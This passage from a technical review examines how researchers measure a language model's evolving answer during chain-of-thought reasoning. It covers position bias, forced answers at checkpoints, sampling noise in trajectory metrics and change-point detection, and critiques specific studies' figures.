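| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap for six of the eight models. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the direct answers don't clearly show this, since DeepSeek-V4 had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B. The bias was often worse in other languages. GPT-5.2 had a 20.8-point gap in Chinese with a chain of thought. Turning on DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode reduced its gap further, and Li and colleagues describe thinking models as almost immune.

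Other results are less reassuring. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models chose between economic options. Reasoning before choosing increased the estimated position bias in three of them and reversed its direction in the fourth. These choices have no correct answer, so the reasoning may have provided less basis for overriding a preference for a position. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a medical model gave the same answer across all five orderings of the options on only 23.4% of questions.

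These studies scored final answers, so none of them shows how large the bias is when a model has to answer halfway through its reasoning.

### Answers of different lengths

Worded options also differ in length. The usual length normalisation is the average log-probability per token, which Wang and Zhu used. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to answers that follow the model's own reasoning. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes instead makes the result independent of how a model splits text into tokens. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes this advantage for bytes.

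No version works best in every case. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but not for every model trained in the study. According to *OLMES* (2024), the two methods give similar results when the answers are fairly long or similar in length.

Neither length normalisation nor rescaling the scores to sum to one adds up the probabilities of an answer's alternative wordings. *JET* (2026) points out that adding or duplicating an option also changes the rescaled values.

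### What the corrections do to a trajectory

There appears to be no published study that has tested these corrections on a trajectory, so what follows is reasoning from the formulas. The simplest approach is to estimate one prior π and use it at every checkpoint k:

log score_k(a) = log p_k(a) − log π(a)

Each option's log-probability curve moves up or down by a constant and keeps its shape. Since the constants differ between options, the correction can change which option leads and when the curves cross. Suppose the model in the running example has a prior of .40 for B and .20 for each of the other letters. Dividing the option shares by this prior and rescaling them gives:

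| Share of reasoning written | B, original share | C, original share | B, corrected share | C, corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | .50 | .20 | .33 | .27 |
| 25% | .50 | .30 | .33 | .40 |
| 50% | .40 | .40 | .25 | .50 |
| 75% | .20 | .70 | .11 | .78 |
| 100% | .04 | .92 | .02 | .94 |

With the correction, C takes the lead by the 25% checkpoint instead of after the midpoint. With a threshold of .75, the settling point moves from 100% to 75%. A claim that the model switched answers halfway through could therefore depend entirely on an uncorrected preference for B. At each checkpoint, rescaling shifts the log curves of all options equally, so the correction still changes the distance between B and C by the same amount throughout.

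The correction matters most when the options are close and hardly changes the last row, so the smaller gap that Li and colleagues found after reasoning has two possible explanations. The letter preference may have weakened, or it may have stayed the same while the reasoning produced a lead too large for it to overturn. A fixed prior would be right if the preference stayed the same, but would overcorrect the late checkpoints if it weakened.

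Re-estimating the prior at every checkpoint would allow for such a change but can alter the shape of the curves. In the original shares, the ratio of C to B rises from .6 at 25% to 1 at 50%. If the estimated prior favoured B by two to one at 25% and C by two to one at 50%, the corrected ratio would fall from 1.2 to .5. The corrected curves would then show the model moving towards B, whereas the original curves showed it moving towards C.

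There are good reasons to expect the prior to change. GPT-3's tendency to repeat labels near the end of the prompt suggests that a prefix that has just mentioned B could temporarily raise B's probability. But it is hard to measure this preference without also removing the effect of the reasoning:

- If researchers replace the question with "N/A" and keep the prefix, the prefix may still contain the argument for C. The estimated prior would then favour C, and dividing by it would remove the evidence that the curve is meant to show.
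- If they reorder the options and keep the prefix, a sentence such as "so B can't be right" now refers to a different option. They would have to change every reference to a letter in the prefix, including indirect ones such as "the second option".
- If they generate new reasoning for each order, the text is consistent, but each order has its own chain of thought. The average then describes several chains and not the original one.

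Length normalisation divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens instead of subtracting a constant. If the log-probability of a four-token answer rises from −8 to −4, the normalised value rises only from −2 to −1. The curve rises and falls in the same places but is a quarter as steep, while a one-token answer's curve doesn't change. Comparing how fast two answers of different lengths gained support is therefore risky under either method.

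An uncorrected preference can also affect comparisons between questions. To predict whether an answer is correct, Yu and colleagues average the final answer's share over all reasoning steps, without correcting for the model's letter preference. If a model favours C, chains that end in C will tend to score higher, whether right or wrong. The score still had an AUC of .752 on MMLU for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, so it is useful for predicting correctness, but nobody seems to have checked whether removing the letter preference would improve it.

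For averages over many questions, the safest approach is probably to randomise the order of the options before generating each chain, so that a preference for B helps each answer equally often, whether correct or incorrect. For a single question, researchers could generate several chains in each of the four rotated orders and track each option by its content. An early lead that stays with the letter B, whichever option it labels, would be a sign of bias.

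## When the model is stopped before it has finished reasoning

An early lead for a wrong option can also come from an unfinished calculation. A model that has to answer while it is still working may give the last number it reached, and the forced-answer curve will show that number as the model's current answer.

### Two wrong answers from unfinished reasoning

Wang and Zhu give two examples from Qwen3-32B, both using the first tenth of the reasoning as the prefix. In each, all eight free continuations ended with the correct answer, but the forced answer was wrong.

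One problem defines f(x) = 2^x and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The full calculation has five steps.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| f(1) | 2 |
| f(f(1)) | 4 |
| f(f(f(1))) | 16 |
| f(f(f(f(1)))) | 65,536 |
| Square root | 256 |

The forced answer was 4. Wang and Zhu describe this as f(1), the result of the first step, but f(1) is 2 and 4 is f(f(1)). The model may also have applied f three times instead of four, reached 16, and taken the square root to get 4. We can't tell from the forced answer alone whether the model miscounted or was stopped partway through the calculation.

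The other case is the alternating sum described earlier, 1 − 2 + … + 99 − 100, for which the model answered 50 instead of −50. Wang and Zhu classify this as a dropped sign. But the usual method groups the terms into 50 pairs that each equal −1, so 50 could also be the number of pairs. The forced answer stayed at 50 through 80% of the chain. By then the model had probably worked out the sum, so the suffix seems a more likely cause of the later errors than unfinished work.

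On a multiple-choice test, an intermediate value is most misleading when it matches one of the options. Suppose the running example used the question about f, with 4 as option B and 256 as option C. B might then lead early only because the model had reached 4 as a step toward 256. The curves would show a switch from B to C, although 4 was never given as the final answer in the reasoning.

### How large the gap was

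Wang and Zhu tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with thinking on and off, and gpt-oss-120b. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, they counted a problem as recoverable if at least six of the eight continuations from its prefix were correct. At the 10% checkpoint, 70% of the MATH-500 problems were recoverable, but only 34% had a correct forced answer.

They call this difference the detection–extraction gap. The table shows the gap they report at five checkpoints, in percentage points.

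| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 54 | 44 | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 51 | 40 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 41 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70 | 55 | 38 | 12 | 6 |

The gap clearly closes as the reasoning goes on, but its starting size is less certain. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, subtracting the 34% from the 70% of recoverable problems gives 36 points, not 54, and subtracting it from the 75% success rate reported for the continuations gives 41. The starting values for the other two Qwen3 rows also differ by about six points from the success rates reported elsewhere in the study, and only the value for gpt-oss-120b matches.

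Wang and Zhu argue that difficulty can't explain the gap, because the gap was largest for gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate model. But gpt-oss-120b also wrote shorter chains, averaging 823 tokens compared with 2,878 for Qwen3-32B with thinking on. When the models had to answer after a tenth of the chain, gpt-oss-120b had therefore written about 82 tokens on average and Qwen3-32B about 288.

### What the 42% refers to

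Wang and Zhu report in their abstract that forced answers failed on 42% of the cases where continuations recovered the answer, but this figure appears to have the wrong denominator. They analysed 208 problems that were recoverable but had a wrong forced answer, which is 42% of all 500 problems. Only about 350 problems were recoverable, so the forced answer failed on about 59% of them. Calculating the number of recoverable problems from the 75% success rate would give about 55%.

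The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the rest of the comparison approximately.

| Number of problems | Forced answer correct | Forced answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 142 | 208 | 350 |
| Not recoverable | 28 | 122 | 150 |
| Total | 170 | 330 | 500 |

The 36-point gap is a net figure. The continuations succeeded and the forced answer failed on 208 problems, while on about 28 others the forced answer was correct but fewer than six continuations were.

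The two readings also seem to be related, since the table shows that the forced answer was correct on about 41% of the recoverable problems and 19% of the others. Wang and Zhu conclude that how often continuations succeed does not predict the forced answer, because the average success rates were 98.4% and 97.5% in the groups they compared. But those groups seem to include only recoverable problems. If so, every problem in them had a success rate of at least 75%, which left little room for a difference.

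### What the wrong answers looked like

Wang and Zhu sorted the 208 failures into three groups. In 59%, the model wrote at most two characters, which they interpret as answering too soon. In 30% it gave a recognisable intermediate result, and in 11% it made a small error such as a wrong sign.

These groups overlap, since the answers in both main examples, "4" and "50", would also qualify as short answers. A short answer could be an intermediate result, a near miss or a guess. Only the 30% clearly support the idea of a half-finished calculation, though the true share may be higher. Searching the prefix for the forced answer would help to separate these cases. If "= 4" appears just before the cut, for example, the model has probably repeated an intermediate result.

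The procedure may have caused some errors because it stopped the forced answer at the first closing brace, which would cut `\frac{3}{4}` off after the 3. Wang and Zhu found no failures that were purely due to format, but they don't explain how they would have classified a truncated fraction. Truncation would also affect late checkpoints, where the gap was only a few points, so it can't account for most of the early gap.

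### Forced answers that were no better than guessing

The forced answers were especially poor on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. The table shows the results at the 10% checkpoint.

| Model | Forced answer correct | Continuations correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 34% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 34% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 40% | 65% |
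| gpt-oss-120b | 19% | 82% |

With 198 questions, the standard error of a score from guessing is about three percentage points. Qwen3-8B with thinking on therefore did no better than guessing, and gpt-oss-120b scored about two standard errors below it. A model that always named one of the four letters would rarely score that low, so gpt-oss-120b probably often failed to give a valid letter.

Ballon and colleagues told the same model to reply with a single letter, and it scored 42.3% on the same questions without any reasoning. If the forced score here had been that high, the gap would have been about 40 points instead of 63. Much of the gap for this model may therefore come from the form of the answer rather than from unfinished reasoning.

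### What the total variation bound requires

Wang and Zhu use the gap as a lower bound on the total variation distance between the continuation and forced-answer distributions. The following example uses invented probabilities for the question about f.

| Answer | Continuation | Forced answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | .80 | .30 | .50 |
| 16 | .15 | .05 | .10 |
| 4 | .05 | .65 | .60 |

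The total variation distance is .60, but the gap for the correct answer is .50, because the probability of 4 changes the most.

The inequality is sound, but using it to measure the effect of a suffix requires several conditions:

- **The outcomes must be final answers.** A continuation may run to thousands of tokens and a forced answer to only a few. As distributions over whole texts, they would be almost entirely different even if they always led to the same answer. Both texts therefore have to be reduced to a parsed answer first, by the same rules. Comparing next-token probabilities would not work either, because the continuation's answer comes much later.
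- **Both sides must count the same event.** If researchers leave unfinished continuations out of the average but count a forced reply with no answer as wrong, the gap partly reflects their scoring rules.
- **The gap must be a difference in probability.** Suppose the chance of a correct answer were exactly .75 on every problem, with or without the suffix. The distance could then be zero. But every problem would meet the 75% threshold for being recoverable, while only 75% of the forced answers would be correct, giving a gap of 25 points. The difference between 70% and 34% is a gap of this kind, so it does not set a minimum for the distance.
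- **The decoding must match.** Wang and Zhu sampled the continuations but used greedy decoding for the forced answers. Suppose a model gave the correct answer a probability of .45 and one wrong answer .55, with or without the suffix. Greedy decoding would always return the wrong answer, and the gap would be 45 points although the suffix had changed nothing.

Even when all of these conditions hold, the bound does not explain the difference. Adding a suffix changes the text and also prevents any further reasoning. Wang and Zhu attribute the gap to the change in text and count its decline at later checkpoints as a confirmed prediction. But the gap would also decline if unfinished reasoning caused it, because less reasoning remains at later checkpoints. The gap identity holds whatever the cause, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

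### Whether the model already knew the answer

The study's subtitle claims that models know the answer before they can say it. A successful continuation does not show whether the model already had the answer at the checkpoint or worked it out afterwards.

The length of the continuations is consistent with the model still working on the problem. From the 10% checkpoint on MATH-500, they were slightly longer than the rest of the original chain, so the model did not cut its reasoning short to give an answer it already had. From the halfway point they were 16% longer, and for Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond they were 45% longer. Length is not conclusive evidence, though, because a model may keep writing long after it could have answered.

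In the small test with closely spaced checkpoints, continuations succeeded about 90% of the time after only 2% of the chain (roughly 60 tokens). Wang and Zhu take this as a sign that the answer became available even earlier than their main experiment suggests. It seems more likely that the model could solve these problems from the question alone.

They also compared the average success of continuations with the accuracy of a majority vote over eight complete chains, which the models wrote from the bare question. The table shows this comparison for problems that the model had already solved at least once.

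| Model and test | No prefix | 10% prefix | 30% prefix | 50% prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on, MATH-500 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on, GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on, GPQA Diamond | 64.2% | 64.4% | 67.9% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off, GPQA Diamond | 59.2% | 59.8% | 64.4% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 78.3% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 87.1% |

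The first tenth of the reasoning added only 0.2 to 3.4 points. Wang and Zhu argue that this is consistent with the prefix containing an answer the model had already computed. But if the model does almost as well without the prefix, its success with the prefix is little evidence that the prefix contained the answer.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a majority vote is usually more accurate than the average chain, so the prefix may have helped more than the table suggests. Second, Wang and Zhu report much lower scores elsewhere for the same kind of vote, including 71.8% on MATH-500 and 53.0% on GPQA Diamond for Qwen3-32B with thinking on. The restriction to solved problems may explain part of the difference. But a single chain from that model scored 82% and 81% on these tests, and it would be surprising if a vote over eight complete chains did so much worse. It is therefore unclear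 how much the prefix helped, particularly on GPQA Diamond.

The test that replaced 30% of the prefix's tokens with random ones has the same problem, since the model could still read the question and start again. On 50 problems, the success rate of continuations fell from 97.5% to 94.8% at the 10% checkpoint and from 97.8% to 88.5% at the halfway point.

The larger drop at the halfway point might mean that the longer prefix contained more useful work, or that the larger amount of random text was more distracting. Scoring the model on the same 50 problems without any prefix would help distinguish these explanations. If that score were about 95%, the damaged 10% prefix would have contributed nothing, and the damaged 50% prefix would have made the model's answers worse.

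Hidden-state probes test early knowledge better because they use activations the model has already computed, without allowing further reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, Boppana and colleagues' probes began near chance and improved gradually, like their forced answers. One of their models was gpt-oss-120b, whose continuations from the 10% checkpoint were correct 82% of the time in the other study. A probe can miss information that is present, but this pattern suggests that the model usually worked out the answer later. On the easier MMLU questions, the probes were accurate almost from the start, so early knowledge is more plausible there.

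Boppana and colleagues also have some evidence that forcing an answer can fail to reveal one the model already has. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probes became more accurate as the models reasoned through MMLU questions, while forced answers barely improved. They suggest that the forcing prompt may be the cause because the model would not have written it itself. That would support part of the argument about suffixes. However, a probe trained on final answers might detect where the reasoning is heading before the model has reached an answer.

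### Reasoning that continues after the stop

Models sometimes keep reasoning after their reasoning section is closed. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of several open models at points from 10% to 90% of the way through and measured the length of the answers that followed. Their main tests used Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's Magistral Small.

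When reasoning was cut off early on difficult mathematics and programming problems, the answers were sometimes up to ten times as long as those that followed complete reasoning, because the models continued reasoning in the answer. Starting the answer for them, with a box for mathematics or a code block for programming, tended to make the mathematical answers shorter and less accurate. It made little difference to the programming answers because the models often continued reasoning in the code comments. In one program, the model used comments to test and reject a series of conditions for deciding whether a road is essential to every shortest route.

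Asking the model to keep its reasoning brief did not prevent this. Wu and colleagues tried one such method, Chain of Draft, with Qwen3-8B. When they cut the reasoning off at 30%, the model's answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on competition mathematics and 6.27 times on programming problems.

In one of their examples, Chris is 4, Ben is "two times older" than Chris, and Caroline is "three times older" than Ben. The researchers stopped Qwen3-1.7B while it was still discussing what "times older" means and started a boxed answer for Caroline's age. The model wrote 12, then worked through the problem step by step and gave a second answer, 24. Twelve is three times Chris's age, so the model may have skipped Ben. The recorded result therefore depends on whether a program stores the first answer or the last.

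In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often five models continued reasoning after being stopped. They searched the text that followed for new thinking markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually".

| Model | Stopped early | Stopped later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Nearly 50% | Still substantial, with another rise near the end |
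| Qwen3.5-9B | Considerable | Generally lower |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | A sharp peak at the start | Falls quickly |
| Gemma 4 E4B | About 20% | Close to zero |
| gpt-oss-20b | Almost none | Almost none |

The models differ enough that a stopping procedure tested on one may not work on another. Stopping later usually helped, but the late rise for Qwen3.5-4B shows that it does not do so reliably.

The rates are approximate because, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, their word search can misidentify continued reasoning. An ordinary answer may contain "actually", while the step-by-step solution to the age problem contains none of the three words. A low rate therefore does not rule out long calculations in the answer. Combining the word search with answer length would give a better measure.

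This matters most when researchers let the model write its forced answer in full. Nguyen and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens after a stop, enough to complete many calculations. The forced answer can then include continued reasoning, and its accuracy may overstate what the model could have answered at once. A limit of a few dozen tokens reduces the problem. Researchers can also record the first answer and count the tokens before it. Reading a single token leaves no room for extra reasoning, but the option mass may be low.

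A correct forced answer can also follow reasoning that does not support it. Nguyen and colleagues asked another language model to rate, from 10 to 100, how well the retained reasoning justified each answer. For correct answers from gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, the average was 85.2 after complete reasoning and between 66.3 and 70.2 with three of the methods for stopping early. For Qwen3.5-4B, the drop was smaller, from 93.9 to between 87.6 and 90.3. Some of the correct answers may have come from memory, a guess or work done after the stop. An answer at an early checkpoint can therefore be correct before the calculation is complete, and it can also be wrong when the model is on the right track.

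### Whether mentioning an option raises its probability

When a model is stopped mid-reasoning and forced to answer, it can give the last number it wrote. The last option mentioned might likewise gain probability just from being mentioned. If so, a model that discusses its options in turn would produce a series of small probability peaks, even if it favoured the same option throughout. Wang and Zhu, Boppana et al., Wu et al., and Nguyen et al. did not test for this effect.

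The inserted-answer experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer, but its passage claimed that the wrong answer was correct, which is much stronger than a neutral mention.

One example from Boppana and colleagues suggests the opposite. On a question about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in option B stayed above 90%. This is only one case, and the model's early confidence left little room for change. The probe was also trained to predict the final answer, so it may have learned to ignore passing mentions. Forcing the model to answer early might have given a different result.

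Researchers could use a simple test to check directly whether mentioning an option raises its share of the option mass. At the 50% checkpoint of the running example, B and C each have 40%. Researchers could make four copies of the prefix and end each with a neutral sentence about a different option, such as "Next, consider option B." A fifth copy could end with "Next, consider the options." to measure the effect of adding any sentence at all. If B's share rose to 55% after the sentence about B, and C's rose as much after the sentence about C, the apparent leader at that checkpoint could depend on which option the model had mentioned last.

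Comparing natural checkpoints before and after the model mentions an option would be less informative, because the model may spend more time on options it already favours. The added sentences avoid this problem by treating every option the same way from the same prefix. Repeating the test at 75%, where C leads B by 70% to 20%, would show whether the effect is large enough to change a clear lead or only a close one.

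## Describing the curve: switches, jumps and noise

A trajectory with four options and five checkpoints contains 20 probabilities, and a long chain of thought can produce hundreds. Researchers therefore reduce each curve to a few measures, such as how often the leading answer changed and how far the probabilities moved. Several of these measures are high even when the underlying probabilities have not changed, because sampling error moves the curve.

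### Measures on the running example

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define their measures for the continuation distribution, but the formulas apply to any series of distributions. The calculations below use the option shares from the running example.

Entropy describes how widely the probability is spread:

H_k = −Σ_a s_k(a) ln s_k(a)

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H_k), is the effective number of answers, which is 1 if one answer has all the probability and 4 if four answers have equal shares. The last column of the table gives the total variation distance from the previous checkpoint.

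| Share of reasoning written | Entropy | Effective number of answers | Leading answer | Distance from previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.22 | 3.4 | B | – |
| 25% | 1.17 | 3.2 | B | .10 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 3.3 | B and C | .10 |
| 75% | .87 | 2.4 | C | .30 |
| 100% | .36 | 1.4 | C | .22 |

The distances add up to a total movement of .72, and the distance between the first and last distributions is also .72. Directness is the second figure divided by the first. Here it is 1, the highest possible value, because C never lost share and no other option gained any. A path that went back and forth would have a lower directness.

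The result depends on using shares. If we treat all other tokens as a fifth outcome and use raw probabilities, the total movement is .98 and the start-to-end distance is .83, so directness falls to .85. B's raw probability rose and then fell, and this measure counts both changes.

The tie at 50% makes the number of answer switches depend on the counting method. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compare the whole set of leading answers, so they would count two switches, from B to the tie and from the tie to C. A program that keeps one letter per checkpoint would count one switch, and its tie-breaking rule would determine whether that switch came before or after the midpoint. It seems clearest to report one switch from B to C, somewhere between 25% and 75%, and to report the tie separately.

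The settling point is 75% with a threshold of .6 and 100% with a threshold of .8. Only one reading is above the .8 threshold, so there is no evidence that C would have stayed above it. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use .8 and leave out chains that never settle, so their average settling points describe only the chains that do.

### Opposite answers with the same entropy

Entropy does not depend on which answer has which probability. Suppose one chain gives A .9 and B .1 at every checkpoint, while another gives A .1 and B .9. Both have an effective number of about 1.4 throughout, but if A is correct, only the first chain ever favours the correct answer.

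Entropy can also stay constant while the leading answer changes within a single chain. If the shares of A and B go from .9 and .1 to .1 and .9 and back again, the entropy curve is flat, but the total movement is 1.6 and the leading answer changes twice.

The other measures share part of this weakness. If we swapped the labels B and C in every row of the running example, the total movement, directness, number of switches and settling point would stay the same, but the model would finish on B instead of C. Researchers need to report which answer gained probability as well as how much the probability moved.

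To include this information, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sort chains by when the correct answer led. If C is correct, the running example is a "rescue", because the correct answer trailed at first and led at the end. If B is correct, it is an "escape".

### Movement without any change

Suppose a model is equally likely to end with B or C at each of two successive checkpoints, and a researcher samples eight continuations from each. If five continuations from the first checkpoint and three from the second end with B, the measured distance is .25, although the true distance is zero.

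Chance differences do not cancel out here, because a distance cannot be negative. For an even split between two answers and N samples at each checkpoint, the expected measured distance is:

E[distance] = C(2N, N) / 2^(2N) ≈ 1 / √(πN)

C(2N, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from 2N.

| Samples at each checkpoint | Expected distance when nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| 8 | .20 |
| 16 | .14 |
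| 32 | .10 |
| 128 | .05 |

With eight samples, a measured distance of .25 or more would occur 45% of the time, and one of .50 or more about 8%. The two smallest movements in the running example, both .10, would be well within the noise if they came from eight samples.

The errors build up along a chain. If nothing really changed over ten transitions, taking eight samples per checkpoint would still give a total movement of about 2, but a start-to-end distance of about .2. Directness would be around .1, and the chain would appear to have gone back and forth repeatedly.

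Counts of switches have the same problem. If the probability stayed evenly split between two answers, the set of leading answers in 16 samples would differ between successive checkpoints 64% of the time. Sampling noise can also make settling points later. If an answer had a constant probability of .9, an estimate from 16 samples would fall below .8 about 7% of the time. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one such dip would be about 50%.

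### What sixteen models showed

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues placed a checkpoint every 16 tokens and drew 16 samples at each. They tested 16 open-weight models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions, and limited answers to 600 tokens. Most models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and only one was a specialised reasoning model.

Models with similar accuracy often reached their correct answers in different ways. For some, the correct answer led throughout on many questions, while others more often recovered from a wrong start. Chains with similar entropy curves could also have different leading answers, as expected from the swapped-label example.

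The most accurate quarter of the model and task combinations (average accuracy 78.8%) had fewer effective answers, fewer switches, less movement and earlier settling points than average. Sampling error could explain part of this pattern. With 16 samples, the expected measured distance for an unchanging distribution is .14 for an even split but only .06 for a split of 95 to 5. A model that is usually sure of its answer would appear to move less than an unsure one even if neither model's probabilities were changing.

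The quarter with the shortest chains had the opposite pattern and unusually direct paths. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues present this as evidence that different goals favour different kinds of reasoning. But these chains averaged 56 tokens and only 18.6% accuracy, so they are poor examples of efficient reasoning. Their short length may also explain some of the directness. If nothing changed, a chain of 56 tokens would have a directness of about .25 and one of 240 tokens about .07, because the longer chain has more transitions to add noise.

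Most of the variation was between chains from the same model on the same task, which accounted for about 64% of the variance in the settling point. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that the measures capture meaningful differences between individual chains. But they generated only one chain per question, so the figure combines differences between questions, differences between the chains a model could have generated for the same question, and sampling error. Splitting each set of 16 continuations into two sets of eight and calculating every measure on both would show how much was sampling error.

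Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had a clearer effect. In six pairs of tuned and untuned models, the tuned ones had narrower distributions, fewer switches and earlier settling points on average. They were also more accurate, so the same difference in noise could affect these comparisons.

### Brief flips and a smoothing rule

Datta and colleagues took the most probable option directly from the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so their readings there contain no sampling error. The forced answer still often changed for one to three sentences and then changed back. They report an average of about three such flips per chain overall, with about 1.6 on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 on numeric ones.

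To remove the flips, they accept a new answer only after it has appeared in k consecutive readings. Until then, the rule keeps the previous answer. Here is an invented sequence with k = 3:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Smoothed answer | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

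The rule removes the flip to B and reduces the number of switches from three to one. It also records the change to D two readings late. Because the rule uses only current and past readings, a program can apply it while the model is still writing.

Smoothing can hide a change near the end of the chain. If we break the tie in the running example in favour of B, the sequence is B, B, B, C, C. With k = 3, the smoothed answer is still B at the end, even though C has a share of .92.

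This error is especially common in short chains. On search queries, gpt-oss-20b in its high-effort setting kept the same answer throughout in 74.7% of cases before smoothing and 97.3% after. Some of the removed switches were probably genuine late changes. Qwen3-4B's chains on multiple-choice questions were much longer, and that share rose only from 58.6% to 67.0%.

### What the headline figures measure

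Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last switch. Both figures appear to come from the smoothed sequences. Weighting the four tasks by their number of queries gives a change rate of 31% with smoothing and 37% without it. Taking the unweighted mean of the four task averages for tokens after the last switch gives 756 with smoothing and 549 without it.

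The 32% also combines very different tasks. With smoothing, the answer changed on 76.5% of numeric problems, 33% of multiple-choice questions, 37% of search queries and 1.2% of tool choices. Adding more tool choices to the sample would lower the overall rate even if the model stayed the same.

The 760-token average seems to cover only queries where the answer switched. If it included unchanged answers, all of their reasoning would count as coming after the decision, and the reported percentages would be much higher. Only about 12 of 1,000 tool-choice queries had a switch, yet their average of 856 tokens appears to make up a quarter of the headline figure.

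Results were mixed on harder tests. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, only 16% of the reasoning tokens came after the last switch without smoothing, and 33% with smoothing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the figures were 50% and 67%, but accuracy was only 5.2%, so the stable answers were nearly always wrong.

### Whether an unchanged answer is a decision

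Datta and colleagues describe the answer as decided once it stops changing. Knowing which answer leads at each point isn't enough to establish that it is decided, because the leader may still be gaining probability. In the running example, C leads at both 75% and 100% of the reasoning, but its probability rises from .70 to .92 in between.

A more extreme chain could begin with shares of .26, .25, .25 and .24 and end with .97, .01, .01 and .01. If the same option led throughout, the study would count no switches and classify the answer as fixed from the start, even though the four options had nearly equal shares at the first checkpoint.

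Conversely, two options that each have about half the probability can exchange the lead several times after tiny changes in their shares. The last switch would then come late even if the distribution had barely changed since the start.

A claim that a model has decided on an answer therefore needs at least a settling point, measured on the probabilities with a high threshold. Datta and colleagues could calculate this settling point from their data, because they recorded the logits of all the options on multiple-choice questions. But the result would apply only to forced answers, which could differ from the answers the model would reach if it continued generating.

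### Looking for a single turning point

Researchers were already looking for sudden changes in models that predate today's reasoning models. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied whether a single token could determine the final answer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

They generated one response to each question. At each token position in the response, they took up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the resulting answers by the probabilities of the alternative tokens to get an answer distribution at every position. This took about a million tokens per response, so they analysed only about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

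In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress from her birthday. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, had the highest probability until the response named Mia Sara. Almost all the probability then moved to Mia Sara within one token.

To find such changes automatically, Bigelow and colleagues calculated each distribution's distance from the initial one and fitted straight lines to the resulting series. They used a statistical model to compare fits with and without breaks between the lines, and accepted a change point if the evidence favoured at least one break by more than nine to one.

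| Task | Responses with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |
| MMLU | 43% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% |
| AQuA | 30% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| Tracking a coin | 0% |

This test allows for the possibility of no change, which is a major advantage, but it still gave false alarms. The software rescaled nearly flat curves, which made tiny movements look important. To counter this, Bigelow and colleagues adjusted the software's noise setting by hand and added random noise to the curves, so the percentages depend partly on those adjustments.

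Measuring distance from the start can also hide a switch. If three answers begin with equal probability, shares of .8, .1 and .1 are as far from the start as .1, .8 and .1. The distance would be the same before and after the model switched from the first answer to the second.

The location of a change also matters. Many changes on MMLU, AQuA and the last-letter task came near the end of the response. In the last-letter task, the distribution often stayed uncertain until GPT-3.5 wrote the answer. The distribution has to narrow somewhat at that point, because the continuations can no longer give many different answers.

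### A detector that always finds a jump

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps in newer reasoning models. They cut each chain of thought at many points, forced the model to answer at each one, and measured the probability of the correct answer. For each position, they subtracted the average of the four probabilities before it from the average of the four after it. They called the position with the largest difference the "probability jump".

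This method returns a position for every chain, even if the curve has no jump. If the probability rises evenly from .10 to .90 over 41 readings, the difference between the two averages is about .08 everywhere, so the choice of position is arbitrary.

The method would also find a jump in a curve that was only noise. Suppose 50 readings fluctuate independently around .5 with a standard error of .18, roughly what eight samples per reading would give. Each difference between two averages would have a standard error of .125, and the largest difference would typically be around .25. A reader who saw only that part of the curve could easily mistake the jump for progress.

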